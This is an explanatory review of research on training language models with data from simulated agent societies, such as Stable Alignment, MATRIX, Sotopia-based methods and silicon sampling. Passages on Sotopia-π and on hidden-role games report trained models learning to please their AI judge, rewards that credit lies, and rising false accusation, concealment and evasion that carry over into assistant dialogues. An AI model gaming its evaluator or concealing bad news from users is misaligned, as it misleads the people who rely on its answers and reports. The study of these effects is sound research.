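# Do simulated societies of language models reflect human norms well enough to train on?

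## Norms, simulated societies and the claims to be tested

A simulated society is a set of language-model agents that stand in for people and exchange messages or actions under fixed rules. Social scientists use these societies to study how opinions spread or how groups cooperate. Since 2023, some AI researchers have also used them to produce training data. Many copies of a language model approve or criticise one another's behaviour, and the researchers then train a model on the record. Stable Alignment, a method from 2023, works this way. The approach appeals mostly because of the cost of human annotators, on whom alignment, the work of getting a model to behave as people intend, has relied. In their survey *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out that annotators are expensive and have more trouble judging output as models become more capable.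 The survey lists social interaction among the possible substitutes.

The substitution works only if the agents approve and disapprove of roughly the same things as people. If they don't, training gives the model the norms of a population that does not exist. Testing that assumption first requires defining its terms, starting with "norm".

### What a social norm is

Norms are a group's rules that "mark out what is appropriate, allowed, required, or forbidden" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*). In a queue, for example, the norm is first come, first served.

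A habit can be widely shared without being a social norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which nearly everyone does but nobody does because others do. On Cristina Bicchieri's account, which the entry sets out, people prefer to follow a social norm on condition that they believe others will in fact follow it (an empirical expectation) and believe others think it ought to be followed (a normative expectation). Someone who joins the end of a queue expects the others to wait their turn and to mind if she doesn't. If everyone at a bus stop rushes for the door, the first expectation fails, and even someone committed to queuing starts to push.

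A sanction is a response, such as a glare, a reprimand or a fine, by which a group enforces a norm. Some researchers include sanctions in the definition of a norm. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by observable sanctions. But anthropologists have described norms that carry no sanctions, and people often comply when nobody could catch them. This suggests that a norm is essentially an expectation, which sanctions usually support.

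The word "norm" also has two meanings that matter a good deal for training. A descriptive norm is what people in a group commonly do, and an injunctive norm is what they approve of and expect of one another. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, separated the two with an experiment on 139 visitors returning to their cars in a hospital garage. Each visitor found a handbill under the windscreen wiper and no bin nearby. The experimenters had either strewn the floor with litter or cleaned it, and some visitors had just watched a confederate drop a handbill, which drew their attention to the floor. Among visitors who had not seen this, 32% littered in the dirty garage and 14% in the clean one; among those who had, 54% and 6% did. The fall from 14% to 6% was not significant by itself, but the widening of the gap was. Visitors' behaviour changed with the evidence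 of what other people do, even though society's disapproval of littering was the same in both conditions.

A normative training signal is data or scores that show a model which behaviour people approve of, so it has to reflect the injunctive norm. A model trained on a perfectly realistic record of visitors to the dirty garage would learn to litter.

Even a simple norm like queueing contains a lot of detail. In the 1980s the psychologist Stanley Milgram and colleagues had assistants push into 129 queues around New York. According to *Do You Challenge Queue-Jumpers and Line-Cutters?*, an account of the experiment, only about half of the intrusions drew any reaction, even a dirty look, and in 10% of cases someone physically removed the intruder. The marketing researcher France Leclerc told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that people in a line expect the person right behind the intruder to speak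 up. *Crowds in front of bottlenecks at entrances* mentions an exception for people who ask whether they may cut in. Allon and Hanany (2012) observe in *Cutting in Line* that customers in retail banks try to cut in with an excuse, while in other queues this is aggressively banned.

Researchers disagree about what makes people object to queue jumpers. Milgram's team found that people reacted far more to someone who pushed in directly in front of them than to someone who pushed in several places ahead, though both added the same wait. But *What U2 fans think about queue jumpers* (Jarrett, 2008) reports that fans surveyed by psychologists in a concert queue said they would be just as upset by an intruder behind them as by one in front, whatever their own place in line. In *Neural architecture of social punishment*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine a queue for cinema tickets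 and found that place did matter. Participants were more willing to stop the intruder when more people were affected, when they themselves were further from the front, and when tickets were scarce. Some of this disagreement probably comes from method, since Milgram watched people and the other two studies asked them. Anyone who compares a simulation with "human norms" has to choose between these two kinds of evidence.

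### From agents to training data

A language model continues a text called the prompt. A program turns the model into an agent by writing a new prompt at every step. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) describes the usual parts of such an agent. Each agent has a persona, a description of the person the model should act as, which the researcher may invent, generate with another model or base on real demographic data. It often has a memory, a store of past events from which the program retrieves relevant ones, and sometimes a planning module, in which it writes down what it will do next. In a simulated queue, the prompt might describe a 34-year-old nurse on her way home, include her memory of a man pushing in front of her last week, state that a stranger has just stepped in ahead of her, and ask what she does. The program reads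 the reply, updates the scene and adds the nurse's words to the prompts of the agents around her. If one model plays every agent, all the differences between agents have to come from their prompts, and Larooij and Törnberg warn that models often turn a persona into an exaggerated stereotype.

The design is based on the agent-based model, a simulation in which group patterns arise from how individual agents behave and interact. Epstein (2006), in *Agent-Based Computational Models and Generative Social Science*, lists its typical features: the agents differ from one another, no central controller directs them, they interact mainly with neighbours in some space or network, and they have limited information and computing power. The modeller writes simple rules for the agents and runs the simulation to see what patterns emerge. The classic example is Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation,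 from the early 1970s. In a traditional model of a queue, a rule might be "if someone steps in directly ahead, object with probability one half". A language model replaces that rule with a generated paragraph describing the agent's behaviour, which is much richer but also much harder to inspect.

Interaction records become training data in a few ways. Suppose an agent is asked what to do when the ticket queue is long and the train leaves in five minutes. It first advises walking to the front. Other agents rate this draft poorly and explain why, and the agent changes its advice to asking the people ahead for permission. Cao and colleagues describe two main forms of alignment data, and this exchange yields both. The question and the revised answer form an instruction-response pair, which a model can learn to imitate. The revised answer and the draft form a preference pair, which is used in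 training to raise the probability of the better answer and lower that of the worse. Preference pairs can also train a reward model, which scores new answers during later training. In all these cases the agents' verdict replaces a human annotator's, and no later step corrects it.

### Validation depends on the use

Engineers and social scientists worked out how to judge simulations long before language models existed. Sargent's *Verification and validation of simulation models* (2013) separates verification, which checks that the program does what its designer intended, from validation, which checks that the model has a "satisfactory range of accuracy consistent with the intended application". Operational validity, the part of validation that concerns output, requires the simulation's results to be accurate enough for its purpose over the whole range of cases where people will use it.

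The definition ties validity to a purpose. A station manager might simulate a ticket hall to decide how many windows to open. If the simulated waiting times come within a minute of the real ones, the simulation is valid for that decision. It may be useless for predicting how passengers treat a queue-jumper, because nobody in it jumps the queue. Its waiting times may also be too inaccurate on the evening before a public holiday. Sargent therefore asks modellers to establish validity separately for each question, and to fix the acceptable error before development or very early in it. He also notes that one failure, under any set of conditions within the intended range, makes the model invalid, while success under many sets of conditions does not guarantee success under the rest.

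Work on language-model societies has mostly used a looser standard. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) cites Larooij and Törnberg's review, in which 22 of 35 studies relied mainly on "believability", or how convincing the behaviour seems to human or machine judges. The same paper observes that researchers tend to validate the agents and then treat the whole simulation as valid. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) explains that this inference fails because collective results also depend on who sees what and the order in which agents act. For example, five agents in a queue may each speak just as a commuter would, but if the program prompts all of them to comment after each intrusion, they will produce more reprimands than any New York queue would.

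*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) argues that how much checking is enough depends on the stakes. Training is a demanding use because the model will answer strangers about situations that never arose in the simulation, so the "range of cases where people will use it" is close to everything people ask about. A sociologist who gets a hypothesis from a simulation can still test it on people.

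### Four claims

The assumption that a simulated society reflects human norms well enough to train on contains four separate claims:

- Judgement match: the society's verdicts agree with people's.
- Distribution match: the agents disagree where people disagree, and as much.
- Process match: norms form, spread and get enforced among the agents as they do among people.
- Transfer: a model trained on the society behaves in new situations in ways that people approve of.

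For a situation *s*, let *p*(*s*) be the share of people who disapprove and *q*(*s*) the share of agents who do. For a yes-or-no verdict, judgement match requires only that *p*(*s*) and *q*(*s*) fall on the same side of one half. Distribution match requires *q*(*s*) to be close to *p*(*s*), both overall and within each group of people that the personas represent. Suppose that 95% of people disapprove of a stranger who barges in and 55% disapprove of a friend who takes a saved place, while all the agents disapprove of both. The majority verdicts agree in both cases, so judgement match is perfect. But a model trained on those agents would learn that taking a saved place is as bad as barging in, and would not learn that people disagree about it.

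A simulation can match the human distribution without matching the process, because different mechanisms can produce the same totals. Epstein illustrates this with a computer-generated fern that looks very like a black spleenwort but forms tip first, then a few branches, then a piece of root, which no plant does. A society of agents might reproduce survey percentages on queue-jumping simply because the underlying model was trained on many surveys and etiquette columns. Larooij and Törnberg call this possibility selection bias, meaning that the model repeats what its training text contains and the interaction contributes nothing. Watching a simulated queue would help to expose it. The person right behind the intruder should object most often, and about half of the intrusions should draw no reaction, not even a dirty look, so agents who all object every time would not match human enforcement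 even if their opinions were right.

Training on a society that passed this test could still produce a badly behaved model. A model trained only on queues at cinemas and stations may apply "first come, first served" in a hospital emergency department, where most people would want the sickest patient to go first. An accurate record of human queues also includes people who push in and bystanders who say nothing. A training method that imitates whatever the agents do will copy this behaviour, and a more realistic simulation will contain more of it. Process match can therefore work against transfer unless the training method separates what the agents do from what they approve of.

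The later claims don't always depend on the earlier ones. A method that uses only the agents' final ratings could transfer well with no process match at all. If a method's advocates credit the interaction itself with the improvement, the method does need process match, or at least needs to beat one model working alone. Transfer is the claim that matters to the eventual user, and researchers can measure it directly. The other three still matter because researchers can measure transfer only in situations that someone thought to test. For everything else, the case for expecting good behaviour has to rest on how well the source of the training signal resembles the people it replaces.

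### Matching a norm and justifying it

All four claims take human approval as the standard, but none implies that existing norms deserve to be copied, and many norms don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* entry discusses norms that discriminate against women and minorities, and norms that persist although most people in the group dislike them. An accurate simulation of a society with such norms would reproduce them, and a model that learned them well would succeed on every measure above.

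Sometimes it is unclear what would count as a match. The entry cites a 1972 study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet the landlords estimated that only half of other landlords would be. Agents built on the landlords' own attitudes would accept the couple, while agents built on what landlords expected of one another might well turn them away. Both societies would match something true about the same people, so deciding which to train on requires a moral argument and cannot be settled by measuring fit.

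## Experiments that trained models on simulated interactions

The idea of training a language model on a simulated society comes from Stable Alignment, a method that Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) present in *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society*. They argue that people learn norms by acting, hearing what others think and adjusting, whereas a language model learns from a fixed body of text. They therefore let a hundred agents comment on one another's answers and trained a smaller model on the record of these exchanges.

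### How Stable Alignment works

The society, called Sandbox, places 100 agents on a ten-by-ten grid. Liu and colleagues built three versions of it, using the OpenAI models text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4. To guard against model collapse, they kept LLaMA 7B, the model they wanted to train, out of the society. The agents answered 9,662 controversial or risky questions from a dataset released by the AI company Anthropic. One was how to steal from a cash register without getting caught.

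Each round has four steps:

1. One agent receives a question. The program searches its memory for the most similar question it has answered before, adds the old answer to the prompt for consistency, and asks for a draft.
2. Some of the nearby agents read the draft. Each rates it from 1 to 7 for how well it fits "shared social values" and gives a reason. They also rate how much they would like to go on talking to its author.
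3. The first agent revises the draft in the light of this feedback and stores the new version in its memory.
4. Observer agents, which run on ChatGPT and have no memory, rate both the draft and the revision.

The simulation stops when the product of the agents' alignment and engagement ratings no longer rises. It produced 169,000 training samples, which are used in three stages of training. The public releases are smaller, at about 42,000 and 93,800 samples. In the first stage, imitation, the model is given several rated answers to the same question and learns to favour the best. In the second, self-critique, it learns to write the kind of feedback the agents gave. In the third, realignment, the prompt contains a question and a bad answer, and the model learns to criticise that answer and write a better one.

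### The loss function, worked through

The imitation and realignment stages use a loss function, the quantity that training tries to make small, that compares answers to the same question. Each answer *i* has a rating *rᵢ* and an ordinary language-modelling loss *Jᵢ*, which is low when the model assigns the answer a high probability. If answer 1 has the highest rating, the loss for the batch is

*L* = *J*₁ + λ · Σ max(0, *J*₁ − *Jᵢ* + *M* · (*r*₁ − *rᵢ*)),

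where the sum runs over the other answers and *M* is a constant. Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.2 and put four answers in each batch.

Take the question about the cash register, with invented numbers and *M* = 0.5:

| Answer | Rating | Loss *J* | Required gap | Term in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses and explains why | 6 | 1.2 | – | – |
| Refuses curtly | 5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.2 − 2.0 + 0.5 = −0.3, so 0 |
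| Changes the subject | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 − 1.5 + 1.5 = 1.2 |
| Explains how to do it | 1 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.2 − 1.0 + 2.5 = 2.7 |

The terms add up to 3.9, so the loss is 1.2 + 0.2 × 3.9 = 1.98. At this point the model gives the instructions for theft a higher probability than any other answer. Training makes the explained refusal more probable and the two worst answers less probable, until their losses exceed that of the explained refusal by 1.5 and 2.5. The curt refusal's loss is already high enough, so it adds nothing to the sum. The difference in ratings between two answers determines how large the gap between their losses must be.

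The pseudo-code in the paper's appendix instead averages the three terms before setting any negative result to zero, which gives 1.2 here and a total loss of 1.44. Under that version, training also makes the curt refusal less likely, although the agents rated it 5 out of 7.

Stable Alignment's training loss uses a single rating for each answer. If half the raters give an answer 7 and the other half give it 1, the average is 4, the same as for an answer that everyone rates 4. The method therefore cannot teach a model where people disagree, and its results provide little evidence about whether simulated societies match the distribution of human judgments.

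### What the trained model could do

Liu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a version of LLaMA 7B that other researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Human annotators gave each answer on the 200-question main test a score from 1 to 10. The adversarial version adds a bad answer to the end of each question to try to get the model to agree with it. The other four columns give the share of items on which the model preferred the right answer. Moral Stories pairs a moral action with an immoral one, MIC covers chatbot replies that break moral rules of thumb, the ETHICS items concern duties, and TruthfulQA covers misinformation.

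| Model | Main test | Adversarial | Moral Stories | MIC | ETHICS | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 4.34 | 3.28 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Alpaca | 5.49 | 2.52 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Alpaca, imitating approved answers only | 6.31 | 3.49 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Reward model (TRLX) | 5.69 | 5.22 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 6.54 | 5.83 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
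| Ranked answers (RRHF) | 6.40 | 6.24 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Stable Alignment, stage 1 | 6.43 | 6.27 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Stable Alignment, stages 1–2 | 6.56 | 6.59 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Stable Alignment, all stages | 7.35 | 8.23 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| ChatGPT, for reference | 7.72 | 8.43 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Stable Alignment beats every other method in the table and comes close to ChatGPT. Those other methods learned from the same Sandbox data, so the comparison with them shows that Stable Alignment makes better use of the data. It doesn't show whether the data resemble what people approve of.

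The four right-hand columns are more useful for that question, because the simulation did not cover their topics and people supplied the correct answers. On Moral Stories, where guessing would score about 0.5, the model's score rose from 0.40 to 0.78. This is evidence that the training transferred to new topics, and that the model's judgements match people's when one option is plainly worse. It also counts against the suspicion that the model learned only to refuse politely, since these items ask it to choose between actions. That suspicion has some basis, because the published sample answers to risky questions are polite refusals, and Liu and colleagues suggest that a later version should work out what a user intends before rejecting the request.

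On the adversarial test, imitation alone raises the score from Alpaca's 2.52 to 6.27, about level with the best rival method. Most of the final lead over that rival comes from the realignment stage, which raises the score from 6.59 to 8.23, higher than the same model's score without an attack. But realignment prompts and adversarial test items both contain a question and a bad answer, so the model had practised on this form of attack. Its score shows that the practice worked on new questions, and leaves open how the model would handle other kinds of attack.

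Human annotators also judged Stable Alignment at least as good as ChatGPT in 66% of comparisons on the main test and 69% on the adversarial one. They made 1,000 judgements for each pair of models. In a separate study, 206 participants in the United States rated it about as harmless as ChatGPT (5.52 against 5.69 out of 7) and more engaging (4.68 against 4.15). Liu and colleagues caution that a simulation built on public models may mostly reflect mainstream values, and that their simulation treats norms as fixed.

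### The rubric inside the simulation

Sandbox's designers say they aimed to encourage "the emergence of social norms", but the rating prompt given to agents already defines shared social values. Under that definition, an answer should be harmless (not toxic or damaging to society), unbiased (with regard to gender, race or ideology), and honest and helpful (free of false information, with a step-by-step explanation). The designers add that others can adapt this rule to their own requirements. If editing a prompt is enough to change the society's values, the agents are applying values they were given rather than forming their own.

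The evaluation is partly circular. The agents rated answers by four criteria, the model learned to produce answers with high ratings, and human annotators then compared the trained models by almost the same criteria.

The annotators were still free to find the model's answers harmful or dishonest, and mostly they didn't. So agents and people seem to agree, at least roughly, on how the list applies to a particular answer. That would be useful to a designer who has already settled on these values. But the study can't show that people would have chosen the same criteria themselves or given them the same weight.

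Suppose a user asks whether she may take the place a friend saved for her in a ticket queue. One answer tells her to go ahead, and another tells her to start at the back. Both can be harmless, unbiased, honest and helpful, so the list of these criteria in the agents' prompt doesn't determine which answer they should rate higher. Their ratings would then depend on whatever the underlying model has learned about queues, and nobody compared that with human opinion. A fairer test would be to ask a new group of people which answer they approve of, without giving them a list. One could also delete the list from the agents' prompt and see how much their ratings change.

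The agents may also have passed on earlier human ratings instead of replacing them. OpenAI had already trained text-davinci-003, GPT-4 and ChatGPT with human feedback, and in Sandbox a society built on such a model reached high ratings in fewer rounds. Liu and colleagues partly checked for this by running the simulation with only agents that had no reward-model training, such as text-davinci-002. The model trained on that simulation scored 7.31 instead of 7.35 on the main test and 0.52 instead of 0.53 on TruthfulQA, so the agents' earlier training made little difference. They do not say whether ChatGPT still acted as the observer in this run. If it did, a model trained on human feedback still supplied the ratings.

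### One agent against a hundred

To show that the society itself contributes something, researchers need a single-agent baseline, which applies the same training method to data from one model working alone. The appendix to Stable Alignment includes such a baseline, called the "single teacher".

On the main test, the model trained with the single teacher scored 7.22, and the one trained with the full society scored 7.35. Alpaca had started at 5.49, so the single teacher achieved 93% of the improvement. Scores vary by about 1.5 points from answer to answer. If that is the standard deviation over the 200 questions, the difference of 0.13 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.15. Repeating the experiment with LLaMA-2 gave a similar gap, 7.26 against 7.42, so the full society may have a small real advantage.

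The society made a bigger difference on prompts designed to draw out toxic text. On an automatic score where higher is better, Alpaca got 10.6, the single-teacher model 11.5 and the full-society model 13.7, so the single teacher produced only 29% of the full society's improvement over Alpaca. With LLaMA-2, it produced 39%. This is the best evidence in the paper that a society adds something a single model doesn't.

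This result doesn't establish that the number of agents, or any exchange of opinions between them, made the difference. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to the lone agent having no opportunity to improve during the simulation. If so, their baseline removed the revisions along with the neighbours. Separating the two would require a lone model that criticises and revises its own drafts as often as the society does, and the same number of training samples from each. The small gap on the main test doesn't show that simulated societies are useless, because that test uses questions much like those in the simulation and can hardly distinguish a society from a single good teacher.

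### MATRIX, where one model plays every role

*Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation* (Pang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) presents a second method. A monopolylogue is a performance in which one actor plays all the characters. The paper's simulator, MATRIX, has one unaligned model act out the consequences of its own advice.

In the earlier example, the question is about a long ticket queue and a train that leaves in five minutes, and the model's draft answer says to walk to the front. MATRIX breaks the draft into steps and creates a character to carry them out, along with other characters, such as a passenger and a clerk, and objects, such as the ticket machine. The same model also acts as a "social modulator", which checks whether each action is possible, decides which characters notice it and comments on the harm it might do. At the end the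 modulator summarises what happened, and the model uses the summary to criticise and revise its advice. The experiments allowed at most four roles and twelve interactions. Pang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the revised answers and the simulated scenes, so that it could answer well without running a simulation each time.

Since the modulator checks for harm after every feasible action, MATRIX can hardly reproduce the New York queues in which half the intrusions drew no reaction. But the method doesn't need to reproduce how real interactions unfold if it is used only to list possible objections.

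The obvious rival is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method, in which a model criticises and revises its answers according to written principles. Pang and colleagues argue that such principles are too abstract for a model to apply well in context, whereas a simulated scene produces a criticism specific to the request. They support this with a theorem. Let ξ be the highest success rate that a fixed criticism reaches on any request, where success means a harmless and helpful answer. Let λ measure how unreliable the individual criticisms from the simulation are compared with the whole set. MATRIX then does at least as well as the fixed criticism on every request if

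√ξ < 1 − √(1 − e^(−λ)).

For λ = 0.1 the right-hand side is about 0.69, so the theorem applies only if the fixed criticism never succeeds more than about 48% of the time. For λ = 0.5 the limit falls to about 14%. The proof also assumes that all the simulated criticisms together work at least as well as any one of them, which is much of what we want to find out. It takes the set of harmless and helpful answers as given, so it does not establish whose approval defines that set.

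GPT-4 compared answers from a 30-billion-parameter model. On a dataset of helpful and harmful requests, MATRIX won 94% of comparisons with the critique-and-revise step of Constitutional AI and lost 1%. Against the untreated model, it won 81% and lost 7%. On the other three datasets, it won 91%, 83% and 82% of comparisons with the untreated model, and 89%, 80% and 81% with critique-and-revise. Critique-and-revise, as implemented here, seems to have improved the model very little, so it was not hard to beat.

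Other results in the paper provide better support. The share of harmless answers rose with the number of roles and the number of interactions, which suggests that the simulated scene itself helps. Thirty-five volunteers also compared answers to a set of harmful requests, and across 875 ratings they preferred the fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model to GPT-4. With GPT-4 as the judge, the fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter version also beat Stable Alignment, with win rates between 73% and 80%. If GPT-4's judgments are right, a good training signal does not require many separate agents.

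The method does require a model that has already learned the norms. Pang and colleagues say it works by "activating the knowledge about societal norms already inherent in LLMs". This account is plausible, and if it is right, a validation has to check whether that knowledge is accurate. The simulated passengers would have no views of their own, so if the model is wrong about how people regard saved places, every character will be wrong in the same way. Adding roles may bring up objections that the model would otherwise have missed, but it can't correct an error that all the roles share.

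A later simulator from the same group avoids much of this difficulty because it uses its simulated society to provide topics, so whether the agents approve of the right things hardly matters. Tang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Post-Training Data for LLMs through Multi-Agent Simulation*, built agents from 1,000 anonymised profiles of real X users and used their simulated activities to generate realistic requests. An already aligned model then wrote the responses. A model trained on 20,000 of these pairs beat Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was trained on more than 10 million, on two benchmarks.

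### One author or separate agents

A model that plays every character in a simulation may have access to all of their private thoughts. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters in *Is this the real life?*. They used Sotopia, an environment in which two characters with private goals talk to each other, such as a seller who wants a high price for a chair and a buyer who wants a low one. In "script" mode, one model had both characters' goals and secrets and wrote the whole dialogue. In "agents" mode, two separately prompted models took turns, and each had only its own character's information. A third mode kept the agents separate but gave each one the other's secrets.

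Characters in the scripts achieved more of their goals than the separate agents did, according to GPT-4, and human judges found the scripted dialogues more natural. But some of this success came from information that real people wouldn't have. In one task, two strangers at a party try to work out which friend they have in common. On average, the friend's name first came up 13% of the way through the scripts and 39% of the way through the separate agents' conversations. Separate agents that could read each other's secrets did about as well as the scripts on this task, so missing information explains most of the difference.

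In bargaining, however, access to secrets did not bring the separate agents up to the level of the scripts. The scripts ended in a sale 94% of the time, compared with 30% for the separate agents' conversations. It seems that a single author tends to write a happy ending, while a separate agent often walks away from a bad offer.

Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,252 scripted conversations and tested it again in agents mode. Its dialogues became as natural as the scripts. It barely improved at finding a common friend, because it had learned to guess a name early without knowing the other person's list. Its goal score in bargaining rose, and the share of negotiations that ended in a sale went from 30% to 93%. The model had apparently learned from the scripts that haggling ends in agreement, but had learned little about how to haggle.

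Here a simulated society clearly passed on a habit that its designers never asked for. Measured by goals achieved, the habit even looks like a gain in social skill. The study gives no human sales rate for comparison, so the 30% might also be unrealistic. Zhou and colleagues recommend that every study report what its agents know about one another. They class MATRIX as leaning towards the all-knowing kind of simulation, but its modulator hides some actions from some characters, so it probably belongs between the two modes.

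### Training agents to reach their goals

Most of the later work uses Sotopia, which scores an agent mainly on whether it gets what its character wants, whereas Stable Alignment scored an answer on whether other agents approved of it.

In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent social tasks, play both characters and rate from 0 to 10 how far each had reached its goal. They trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on the best of these conversations and then on the best of its own. Both GPT-4 and people then rated the trained model and an agent running on GPT-4 on 14 hard tasks. GPT-4 gave the trained model 5.71 and the GPT-4 agent 5.89, while people gave them 4.29 and 5.25. GPT-4 therefore rated its own agent 0.64 points higher than people did and the trained model 1.42 points higher, and the gap between GPT-4's scores and human scores had grown during training. This is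 what one would expect if the model was learning to produce whatever GPT-4 rates highly. The result is worrying for anyone who wants to replace human ratings with a model's, because GPT-4's ratings alone would not have revealed the problem.

The same human raters also scored the trained model higher than the base model, by 1.11 points for keeping to social rules and by 1.91 for looking after the relationship, although the training had selected only for goal completion. Perhaps GPT-4's successful conversations were also polite, and the model picked up good manners by imitating them.

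*Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) rewards single lines instead of selecting whole conversations. A language model scores the finished conversation, *G*, and then estimates each line's share in the outcome, *A*, between 0 and 1. The line's reward is *G* × *A*. The same method is applied to Sotopia's other dimensions, which include relationships and social rules, and the results are combined in a weighted average. Different models divided the credit similarly, with correlations above 0.7, but this doesn't show that people would divide it the same way.

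Such a reward is a weak signal for teaching norms because it can reward lying. Suppose a man wants to get to the front of a ticket queue, falsely tells the others that his mother is in hospital, and succeeds. If *G* is 9 and the lie gets full credit, the lie earns 9 for goal completion, the highest reward in the conversation. Yu and colleagues note that a misleading claim can help an agent get a better result. The score for social rules might offset this, depending on its weight, but they found that relationships and knowledge-seeking were the most useful additional dimensions for achieving the goal.

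*SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps this set-up but divides the credit among the agent's lines more carefully. The researchers rebuild a conversation with only some of those lines, have the models continue it to the end, and score the result. A line's reward is its Shapley value, a game-theory measure of how much adding the line improves the score, averaged over all the orders in which the lines could be added. In their example with three lines, the second line adds 1.2 in two of the six orders, 0.8 in one, 1.0 in one and 0.6 in two, so its value is 0.9. With GPT-4o as both partner and judge, the method raised goal completion on the hard tasks from 6.68 to 7.18.

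Feng and colleagues had five expert annotators review 14 scenarios. The annotators rated the new model's replies 4.06 out of 5 for being strategic, against 3.41 for Sotopia-RL, and found its division of credit fairer in 67% of comparisons. They agreed with one another moderately well. But the questions concerned strategy and credit, and people may disapprove of a strategic reply. A reply can also be both strategic and approved of, as in a published example where a seller admits that a dresser has lost a handle and offers the detached part. The reward model values this highly as a combination of "transparency + solution". Honesty is rewarded there because it helps to sell the dresser, so the example doesn't show whether the new model would admit to a defect that the buyer could never discover.

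*Social World Model for Lifelong Social Intelligence* (Luo, 2026) gives the simulated people a more direct influence on training. An agent coordinates a group of characters, for example to plan a birthday party on a tight budget, and its reward depends partly on how satisfied they are. The reward also includes estimates of the agent's understanding and efficiency, and the share of the task it completes. Training raised the pass rate of a 7-billion-parameter model from 38% to 64%, or from 17 to 29 of 45 test runs. A version of Google's Gemini passed 27 of 45.

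Luo's variations on the training show that the results depend heavily on the quality of the signal. The full method discards training samples whose scores lack a traceable source or fall below a threshold. The pass rate was 58% with a threshold of 0.7 and zero with a threshold of 0.5. Training on automatic scores that look reasonable can evidently ruin a model. The satisfaction score most needs comparison with humans, because it comes from simulated guests, and real guests may mind a cancelled cake more than simulated ones do.

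### Rewards from the rules of a game

In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models without using language models as judges. They call rewards from such judges expensive, noisy and easy to exploit, and cite the Sotopia-π result among their reasons. They trained instead on games with hidden roles, such as Werewolves, in which villagers try to identify the killers among them by talking and voting. The rules determine who wins, so no model has to judge the outcome.

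Training raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's win rate against a much larger opponent from 33% to 81% on the three games it trained on, and from 39% to 54% on three others. Players on the majority side shared more information and coordinated their votes, and these improvements persisted against an opponent they had not faced in training.

Wins are an objective measure of success in a game, but not of good behavior. Players with a hidden role learned to cast suspicion on players they knew to be innocent, doing so in 22% of their speeches before reinforcement learning, 34% at the main checkpoint and 40% after further training. Over the same period, statements they knew to be false fell from 13% to 7%; a lie that others can check is riskier than an accusation. This shift partly carried over to conversations outside the games in which an assistant had a reason to hide bad news. Outright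 falsehoods fell from 47% to 31% of these dialogues, while concealment and evasion rose from 27% to 45%, and truthful answers did not become significantly more common.

People accept and even admire a well-placed false accusation in a game of Werewolves, but mostly not outside it, and the reward contains nothing that would teach a model the difference. He et al. ran no human evaluation and had no people play in the games, so we don't know how players or users would judge this behaviour.

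## Comparisons with human survey answers

None of these training experiments compared the agents' verdicts with those of a representative sample of people. Surveys make that comparison possible because they record how many people hold each view and who those people are. Most of the research uses silicon samples, which are sets of survey answers that a language model produces when researchers give it a series of personas. A silicon sample is simpler than a society because the simulated respondents never talk to one another. But the agents in a simulated society also get their opinions from a model and a persona, so the errors of silicon samples are probably present before the agents interact.

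### The original claim

Researchers at Brigham Young University proposed silicon sampling in 2023. Responding to critics who said that language models repeat the prejudices of their training text, they argued that a model contains many biases, and that a suitable description of a person can elicit the biases of similar people. To test this, they wrote first-person backstories for real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters, using details from each person's survey record such as race, age, party, ideology and church attendance. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, then completed the sentence "In 2016, I voted for".

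They used real participants for a statistical reason. The share of a population that holds view *v* is

*P*(*v*) = Σ *P*(*v* | *b*) · *P*(*b*),

where the sum runs over all backstories *b*. People who write on the internet are not a cross-section of voters, so a model left to itself gets *P*(*b*) wrong. The survey supplies the right mixture of people. Everything then depends on *P*(*v* | *b*), that is, on whether the model answers as people with that backstory do.

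The researchers called this property algorithmic fidelity and proposed four criteria for it:

- Readers cannot tell the model's answers from human ones.
- Readers can infer the persona from the answers.
- The answers follow naturally from the persona and the question in form, tone and content.
- Ideas, demographics and behaviour are related to one another as they are in human data.

They set no numerical thresholds, and asked instead for repeated support from different data and different groups.

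GPT-3 did well on all four. When it listed four words to describe Republicans or Democrats, judges thought people had written 61.2% of its lists, compared with 61.7% of the lists people did write. Its simulated voters gave Donald Trump 43.2% of the two-party vote in 2016, compared with 47.7% among the survey's participants. Simulated and real votes had tetrachoric correlations of 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94 in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 elections. This measure estimates how closely two yes-or-no answers track each other.

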